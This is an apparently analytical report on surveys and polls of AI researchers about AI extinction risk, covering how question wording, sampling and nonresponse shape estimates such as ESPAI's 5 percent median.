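|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
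| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly fewer people preferred slower progress (35 percent) than faster progress (38 percent). With 675 answers, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The two sides differed more in how strongly they felt, since three times as many people wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress.

The organizers told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the common objection that a cautious company or country that slowed down would fall behind a reckless one. Even so, only about a third thought a slower pace would be best.

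Far more researchers agreed about safety research than about speed, probably in part because slowing down has an obvious drawback. A person who hopes AI will help cure diseases has to accept that slower progress could mean later cures, but can ask for more safety research without giving up anything in particular. If 70 percent wanted more safety research and 65 percent did not prefer slower progress, then at least 35 percent of all researchers held both views, give or take a few points for sampling error.

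## How question wording changes the estimates

People need only a rough opinion to say that safety research deserves more priority, but they have to give a number to answer the extinction questions. Many have no number in mind until someone asks for one. A researcher may feel only that extinction is unlikely but possible, and the wording of the question can influence the percentage they give.

### How a vague feeling becomes 5 percent

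People who are unsure tend to choose round numbers. A researcher who would accept anything from 3 to 7 percent will usually write 5.

The scale itself can also push answers up. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest whole number above zero is 1, which looks like almost nothing, though few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. Someone who thinks a risk is one in a million has to enter either 0, which means impossible, or 0.0001.

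*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 100 percent. Errors near the end of a scale can also be much larger in one direction than the other. If the right answer is 1 percent, a careless respondent can be at most 1 point too low but up to 99 points too high, which inflates the mean more than the median.

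According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than the equivalent "5 percent." Someone might therefore give a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" form than when answering in percentages, even with the same level of worry.

Naming an outcome can make it seem more likely. A respondent who reads a question about human extinction may take it as a hint that informed people consider extinction a real possibility. Open-ended questions avoid this hint by letting people name their own worries.

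Rounding 3 percent up to 5 makes little difference to how seriously anyone should take the risk, but the answer scale would matter far more if many people who answered 5 percent would have answered one in a million on a different scale. A 2022 experiment suggests that this could happen.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experiment was an offshoot of a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters from June to October 2022 to estimate the chances of various global disasters. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. The superforecasters were people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about short-run events such as foreign elections.

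*#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, is an interview about the tournament with Ezra Karger, the institute's research director. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage the organizers merged the teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and the organizers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

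Rewarding accuracy was harder for the long-run questions, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organizers instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every source. That might reflect better judgment, but superforecasters often know one another, which would have made it easier for them to guess each other's answers.

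The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among experts on existential risk in general, a group of only about 15 people. Extinction here included any disaster that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Both groups answered the same question, but the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Before any discussion, the medians had been 6 percent for AI experts and 0.5 percent for superforecasters, and months of argument did little to close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could soon prove them wrong.

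The AI experts' 3 percent is roughly in line with the 5 percent in ESPAI, but only weakly confirms it. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5 percent, so participants knew what others had said. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end.

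The two questions also differed in scope. ESPAI's versions included permanent disempowerment, and most had no deadline. A later Forecasting Research Institute study, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, shows how much such differences can matter. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12 percent. But when the period was a thousand years and the outcomes included the loss of half the population along with a large fall in well-being, the concerned group gave 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

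ESPAI's median answer was 5 percent both when the question set no deadline and when it asked about the next hundred years, so the missing deadline cannot explain much of why ESPAI's figures are higher than the superforecasters'.

### The same people, a million times less worried

To compare its participants with ordinary people, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through an online platform. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI by then. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

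The researchers then went back to the same graduates with a list of about ten events and their probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). They asked the graduates to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percent form | Median in "1 in X" form, after examples |
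|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. A change that large could decide whether concern for people alive today is enough reason to prioritize AI risk.

This experiment doesn't show why the answers fell, because the researchers changed two things at once. The graduates might have given small numbers because "1 in X" makes small numbers easy to write, or because they had just read a list of rare events. In follow-up work the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this could mean these people were bad at estimating small probabilities, or that they only wanted to convey that the risk was very low.

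People who express extinction risk as a percentage can give surprisingly large numbers. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission at the time. By Karger's account, Khan told a New York Times podcast that she was optimistic about AI, then put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15 percent.

The graduates' estimate of 1 in 15 million was supposed to cover every cause of extinction, including asteroids, AI and nuclear war. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed on a 0.004 percent chance (1 in 25,000) of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. That estimate, which rests partly on the geological record, is 600 times the graduates' figure for all causes. If it is even roughly right, the list of rare events pulled the graduates' answers much too low, though their 5 percent could still have been much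 too high.

### Whether the same thing happened to AI researchers

AI Impacts considers it unlikely that ESPAI has a big problem with respondents writing 5 percent when they meant something tiny. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels they must enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent may well stand for probabilities far below 1 percent, but correcting them would not change the median.

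The larger answers are a reason to doubt that 5 percent really meant less than 1 percent. Nearly half of those who got the general question answered 10 percent or more, and if 5 percent meant less than 1 percent, it is hard to say what 10 or 50 percent meant. It would also be strange if many researchers truly believed in a risk above 10 percent and hardly any in a risk near 5.

These arguments are sensible, but they would have applied equally to the college graduates. They too could have entered 0 or 1 the first time, and at least half of them gave extinction from any cause a chance of 5 percent or more. Their median still fell sharply when the form changed. AI Impacts assumes that respondents have a probability in mind and look for the nearest available number. The experiment suggests that many people have only a general sense of worry and use the question to judge what counts as a small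 number.

AI Impacts' better argument is that if comparisons with lightning strikes reliably made people abandon high estimates, those who had thought more about the subject should have come across such comparisons and lowered their answers. In ESPAI, respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. The 22-person study is consistent with this, since its participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and the concerned group still finished at 20 percent.

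However, people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and the institute picked people for its concerned group because they were worried. Much of what worried people read also gives the risk as a percentage.

There is better evidence that practiced forecasters can use very small percentages. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. The experts and superforecasters who gave 0.004 percent for natural causes also answered in percentages. So the percentage scale did not prevent the tournament's AI experts from giving an estimate lower than 3 percent for 2100. ESPAI respondents had less practice and spent minutes on their answers rather than months.

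AI Impacts also points out that researchers have seen the effect only once, in members of the public, and that the lower answers may not be more accurate. Both points are fair, but an effect this large is worth testing again, most obviously on AI researchers. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, according to Karger. An institute employee, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

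If the "1 in X" form lowered the ESPAI median by a factor of only 100, the typical researcher's estimate would still fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. AI Impacts describes the 5 percent median as robust across four versions of the question. Those versions differ in the outcome, the cause and the deadline, but all of them call for a percentage, so they cannot rule out such an effect.

A proper test would randomly assign AI researchers to four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in the "1 in X" form, and one group in each pair would first see a list of rare events. This would show whether the form or the list matters and by how much, but not which answers are closer to the truth. To test accuracy, researchers can ask about risks with known frequencies, such as death by lightning, and compare the estimates each method produces. Karger described an early study of this kind, with a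 few hundred participants, in which some methods did better than others.

### The same future, seventy years apart

ESPAI's questions about dates also show large framing effects. The organizers asked one group when HLMI would arrive and another when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two events should come at nearly the same time, since a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks.

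The combined forecasts reported by Grace and colleagues put them generations apart. The table gives the year by which each has a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the estimates from the two questions differ by 69 years. People who got the question on labor first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them how varied human work is. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it's hard to see how that could account for such a large gap.

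The estimated dates also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example by estimating how long it would be until HLMI had a 50 percent chance of being feasible. The other half got fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, the first group put HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents who see a date 50 years ahead may take 50 years to be a reasonable time to wait, much as those who see a list of rare events may take one in a million to be a reasonable probability.

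The dates also depend on calculations made after the survey. The organizers fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgment. The median risk estimate involves no curve fitting or averaging.

Comparisons between years are more reliable than the dates themselves. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner. Changes in the risk estimates are likewise more reliable than the estimates themselves, because the questions stayed the same.

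The larger the effect of wording, the less someone can rely on the 5 percent estimate. In 2023 researchers expected HLMI in 24 years and full automation of labor in 93, about four times as long. If wording had inflated the risk estimate by the same factor, the corrected figure would be 1.25 percent, still above 1 percent. It would be negligible only if the effect were closer to the one among the college graduates.

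### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can yet check the 5 percent estimate, but we can check how well experts foresaw AI's progress. The 2023 ESPAI respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Their combined forecast gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, by late 2033. The six included solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems and proving new theorems worth publishing.

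Those tasks are much harder than the problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. But results there suggest that forecasters of the time underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' predictions with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent.

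AI researchers have sometimes expected progress too late and sometimes too soon. The expected date moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and subsequent ones, which suggests that the 2016 respondents had expected most of them too soon.

Extinction is harder to forecast than AI's progress in mathematics because it also depends on what governments, companies and armies do, and because forecasters can't learn from earlier mistakes. In mathematics, researchers know which problems AI could solve last year, and they find out when their forecasts are wrong. If experts can be badly wrong about their own field, there is little reason to believe that their 5 percent estimate of extinction risk is right to within a factor of two or three.

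These errors don't show whether 5 percent is too high or too low. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions that now have answers and their views on long-term risk.

If AI arrives earlier than expected, the risk might be higher because there is less time to make it safe. Estimates in a survey after the tournament were higher when respondents had to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, but this may be only because the question changed. Superforecasters who took part gave AI a 0.225 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, while their median for extinction under the 2070 assumption was 1 percent. Among experts, the median went from 2 to 6 percent. The second question, however, covered extinction from any cause, and superforecasters and experts had given the same medians of 1 and 6 percent for that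 in the tournament itself, with no assumption about AI.

ESPAI doesn't support the idea either, since respondents in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than those in 2022 but were less worried that it would end in disaster.

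## What other polls of AI experts found

Wording can change people's estimates a lot, so it helps to look at polls by teams other than AI Impacts. Several teams have polled AI experts since 2012, but few asked for a probability of extinction. Their respondents range from the most-cited scientists in the field to specialists who work on preventing a catastrophe.

### Polls before ChatGPT

Müller and Bostrom ran an early and much-discussed poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would one day exist, and to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)." ESPAI later adopted nearly the same question. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 answered.

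| Group | Answered | Mean probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. People who attend conferences on AGI probably take its dangers more seriously than most engineers do.

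The mean for the whole sample was 18 percent, but two-thirds of the sample came from the conferences. A sample with more Greek engineers and fewer conference-goers would have had a much lower mean, even if each group's opinions were the same. The most-cited authors' 8 percent is close to the mean of 9 percent on ESPAI's long-run question in 2023, though only 29 of those authors answered.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong people. In 2016 he wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gives that title to distinguished researchers. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent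 expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article under a headline stating that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

But he had asked about timing, as Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in a reply. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have been counted in the 67.5 percent. The dates are also consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. Their respondents' median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040, and they thought superintelligence would likely follow within thirty years. "More than 25 years" from 2016 could mean 2045, when most people now alive will still be living.

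The political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues came much closer to repeating ESPAI. In 2019 they invited 2,652 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 answered, about one in five. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, compared with ESPAI's 5 percent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers and says they seemed optimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The gap may come partly from the team's changes to ESPAI's definition of advanced AI, and partly from people's tendency to answer in round numbers, which makes medians jump from one round number to another.

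Support for safety research was about as common among these less worried researchers. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 68 percent wanted it to have more priority, almost the same share as in the 2022 ESPAI. The two teams may have defined safety slightly differently, but support for safety research doesn't seem to depend much on whether the typical researcher puts the chance of the worst outcome at 2 percent or 5 percent.

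Zhang's team also resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. By 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, that group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Unlike ESPAI's comparisons between rounds, this comparison tracks the same people.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The team mainly wanted to describe the views of frequent authors. About 5 percent of these authors, 327 people, were among the 480 who responded, and 36 percent of that group agreed that such a catastrophe was plausible.

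"Plausible" could mean a 1 percent chance to one person and a 20 percent chance to another, so the 36 percent can't be turned into a probability. An all-out nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, so a catastrophe on that scale need not mean extinction. But the question covered only decisions made by AI, so someone worried about terrorists with an obedient AI system had no reason to agree. Improve the News' *Survey* reported the result in its headline as 36 percent of researchers who "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe, though people can find something plausible without fearing it much.

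### The University College London survey

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers to learn what worries they would name without being prompted. The survey is larger than any ESPAI round. The team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. A year later, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) published an analysis of the answers about risk, *What are AI researchers worried about?*

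The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted to an online repository since 2020 and found 165,226 authors. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment. These authors are a broader group than the one ESPAI surveyed and include scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects, although three-quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI.

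O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 percent for this survey, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives 4 percent, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan's team analyzed. The higher figure is about half of ESPAI's 15 percent.

AI Impacts also objects that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias and apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts organizes a survey of its own, but the fraction is correct, since 5,318 people finished and the team used 4,260 of their questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed questionnaires from people who clicked "yes" on the consent form. They also acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

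#### What researchers named

The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people typed an answer. The team tried topic-modeling software, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. The table shows some of these categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
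| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among respondents' concerns. More of them worried about exaggerated claims about AI than about AI ending humanity. One respondent dismissed the rogue superintelligence of science fiction and worried instead about criminals, armies and greedy companies using much stupider AI for their own ends.

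Where existential risk ranks depends partly on how finely the team divided the categories. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story," because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4 percent, though the true combined share may be somewhat lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. If few answers overlapped, a single category for all three would have come fourth, just behind misinformation. But merging malicious use with misuse would have put that category far ahead of all others, at up to 20.5 percent, so no reasonable grouping makes loss of control the leading worry.

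#### Why 3 percent is compatible with 5 percent

The UCL and ESPAI figures are not directly comparable, because UCL's 3 percent is the share of people who named existential risk, while ESPAI's 5 percent is a median probability estimate. Newspaper readers could easily miss this difference and take the UCL result as a refutation of ESPAI.

Suppose that all 3,718 people thought AI had a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction, the ESPAI median, and was certain to flood the internet with misinformation. They might all name misinformation as their biggest worry, since it is certain and has already begun. The survey would then report that 0 percent were most worried about existential risk, even though they all gave extinction a 5 percent chance.

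The same thing happens with ordinary risks. If asked what worries them most about owning a house, many homeowners would mention the mortgage or the roof and few would mention fire, but nearly all homeowners have fire insurance.

ESPAI provides better evidence than any analogy, because its respondents ranked deepfakes well above a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals and still gave a median probability of 5 percent to outcomes as bad as extinction.

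*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years, and to name the three that concerned them most between 2025 and 2030. It was a Delphi study, in which experts rate the same items over several rounds. Because of the time limit, an expert who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would have no reason to name extinction, however likely they thought it was. UCL's question had no such limit, though many people probably answered with the present in mind.

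The UCL result counts against the idea that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It is also a little strange, because one might expect people who really believe there is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone to worry about that more than about hype. Some people may use "worry" only for things they can see happening. Others may write 5 percent when asked for a number without believing it firmly enough to affect their other views about AI.

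#### The case that researchers' concerns are nearer and social

O'Donovan and colleagues argue not only that extinction is rarely the top worry, but also that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI and that most researchers see AI as "normal" technology. The term comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. O'Donovan's team thinks policymakers should work on harms the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones.

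The survey gives them considerable support on what researchers worry about. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which concern what people do with AI after it is released. From a list of possible harms, researchers chose the same top three as the British public had in a 2023 government survey: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

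The evidence that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" is weaker. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. The team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some researchers may have imagined a modest system in the distant future. But believing that machines will inevitably match human intelligence is hard to reconcile with seeing AI as a technology like any other.

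People's worries also varied with their views on AGI. About 5 percent of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Only 2 percent of the first group named hype, compared with 10 percent of the second. Much of the disagreement about which dangers matter may therefore come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

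O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for a probability, as ESPAI does, treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They have a point about uncertainty, since an answer of "5 percent" looks the same whether it comes from a month of thought or from a guess. But ESPAI's percentages do show a wide range of opinion about extinction, with some people answering 0 and one in ten answering 25 percent or more. An open question about the single greatest worry can't show that range, because it doesn't distinguish someone who puts extinction at 0 from someone who puts it at 20 percent if both worry more about something else.

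Their advice to policymakers doesn't follow from the survey alone. The danger most people name first isn't necessarily the one where more effort would do the most good. Someone could accept every number in the UCL results and still think governments should spend more on preventing an unlikely disaster, because nearly everyone already worries about misinformation and few people are working to prevent the disaster.

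### Polls on whether people exaggerate the danger

Field asked directly about exaggeration. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Two-thirds were academics. About 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field knew of through a fellowship program in Cambridge, England.

Respondents rated nine statements. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 121 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone may think that talk of doom on social media is overblown and still expect the people building AI to take precautions.

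About 42 percent of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and 35 percent agreed that people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly. Only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. On average, safety researchers clearly disagreed that people overstate the risks, while academics and people in industry leaned slightly toward agreeing.

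Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one see AI as a tool that its users will control, while people in the other see future AI as an agent that may resist control. The first group knew less about basic AI safety concepts. Field suggests that any attempt to communicate the danger should start by teaching these concepts. But the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The sample also had only 111 people, including about ten safety researchers, so a few unusual respondents could change each group's results considerably.

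O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, which grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 8 percent of the scientists contacted took part. About 41 percent of respondents saw both high risks and high benefits, roughly twice the share among the public, and another 21 percent were simply positive. Those who saw both resemble the ESPAI respondents who expected AI to turn out well but still gave disaster a substantial probability.

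The same paper describes a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77 percent preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

### Opinion on the pace of development

ESPAI's respondents in 2023 were almost evenly split between wanting slower and faster progress. When the UCL team asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, about four in ten said no and 29 percent said yes, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Some of those who said no may be happy with the current pace rather than want a slowdown.

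Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want rapid development, even though they mentioned existential risk more often. Perhaps many of them expected AGI to be so useful that they accepted the danger, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

In Field's survey, 42 percent wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon," and 7 percent wanted nobody ever to build it. Another 28 percent wanted it soon, and 23 percent wanted it as fast as possible. So about half wanted to delay AGI or never build it. But AGI is only one goal of AI research, and someone who wants to postpone it might still hope for faster progress on medical software.

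Respondents to the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 seem to go further, since more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Opinion may well have shifted since the UCL survey. Tech Brew notes that it took place before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and AI has improved enormously since then.

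However, a researcher could want the largest companies to slow their frontier work without wanting AI research as a whole to slow, so this majority may include people who would have chosen "current speed" in ESPAI. The figure also combines people who would slow development a little with people who would stop it. Sandle's summary describes the respondents only as AI researchers. A majority for slowing or stopping would be a major change from 2023 if they were a random sample of conference authors, but much less surprising if they had chosen to take part in a survey about catastrophic risk.

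### Polls of people who work on AI risk

Estimates are much higher among people who work on preventing disaster. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk, the organizers asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, which is the median in ESPAI, and the highest was 95 percent.

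The two surveys used slightly different questions. ESPAI's question was about outcomes caused by AI, while the summit's covered every cause, and at least one participant had nuclear war in mind. Both questions included disempowerment, which participants understood in different ways. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another wouldn't have counted a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

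Even so, selection probably explains most of the gap. People who put the danger at one in a thousand rarely spend their careers on it, and the few who do are not often invited to conferences. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they already agreed, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organizer accepted that the group was heavily selected because the event was about existential risk, but replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the essays and that the results showed a wide range of views.

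An earlier poll gave similar results. In 2021 a researcher sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20 percent for this happening because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

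That wording almost builds longtermism into the question. It measures a disaster by the value lost across the whole future, so someone could answer 30 percent while expecting everyone alive today to live comfortably to old age.

The summit poll also shows that people can estimate a high risk from AI without wanting more research on it. Participants rated whether the field should put more or fewer resources into various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for a takeover by misaligned AI, slightly in favor of less, and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, where 43 of the 59 wanted more. When participants chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. Advocacy and government policy were among the most popular choices.

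These participants were judging where the next dollar or recruit would help most, given what the field was already doing, not whether misaligned AI was dangerous. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward putting more into preventing a misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned toward putting in less. Some participants may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that spending more on one danger meant spending less on another.

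### Interviews and signed statements

In August and September 2025, another team interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress by helping to build its own successors. The researchers came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities such as Stanford and Princeton. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

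In the UCL survey a year earlier, only 1.6 percent of answers mentioned the speed of AI development, the category closest to this danger. Opinion can hardly have moved that far in a year, so the difference probably comes from how the interviews were done. The interviewers chose prominent people, raised the subject themselves, and let the researchers name several severe risks instead of a single greatest worry.

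Interviews are more useful for learning how people reason than for measuring how common their views are. Most interviewees agreed that AI agents would gradually go from assisting developers to doing the work themselves, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at companies. This might be because of what company researchers see at work, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to take jobs there. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for their own use.

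By July 2026, many employees of these companies had publicly expressed concern. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn of a "real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

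The request is more modest than a call to slow down. Someone who wants companies to keep going at full speed for now could sign it if they want the world to be able to slow down later. The statement gives no probability of disaster and doesn't mention extinction, though some signatories allude to it. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive." Laura Weidinger of Google instead wrote about governance, safety and the public interest.

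A statement can't show what share of employees agree with it because, unlike a poll, it doesn't record disagreement. Employees who disagree don't sign, and neither do those who never heard of it. The number of signatures also depends on when they are counted. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher figure the day after publication. Employees may also find it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, when their chief executive has signed.

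A shorter statement from May 2023 comes closer to comparing AI with other causes. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the polls of researchers described here asked for such a comparison. But someone could sign the statement without deciding whether any of these three risks should come before malaria or poverty.

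## Who did not answer, and how much that could matter

The 2023 ESPAI reached 18,459 researchers, and about 85 percent of them did not respond. If those people were less worried about AI than the ones who responded, the published results overstate how worried the field is, an error called nonresponse bias.

A low response rate skews a survey's result if people with one view are more likely to reply than people with another. Suppose half of a town's residents want a new bridge, and one in ten returns a questionnaire about it. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to reply, about half of the replies will favor the bridge, but if supporters are twice as likely to reply, two-thirds will. Sending the questionnaire to a bigger town wouldn't help, because supporters there would reply more often too.

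### Never starting and not finishing

In both recent rounds of ESPAI, many of the people invited gave no answers at all, which survey researchers call unit nonresponse. Item nonresponse, when someone starts the survey but skips a question or quits partway, was much less common in 2023 than in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those contacted who responded | 17% | 15% |
| Share of respondents who finished | 73% | 95% |

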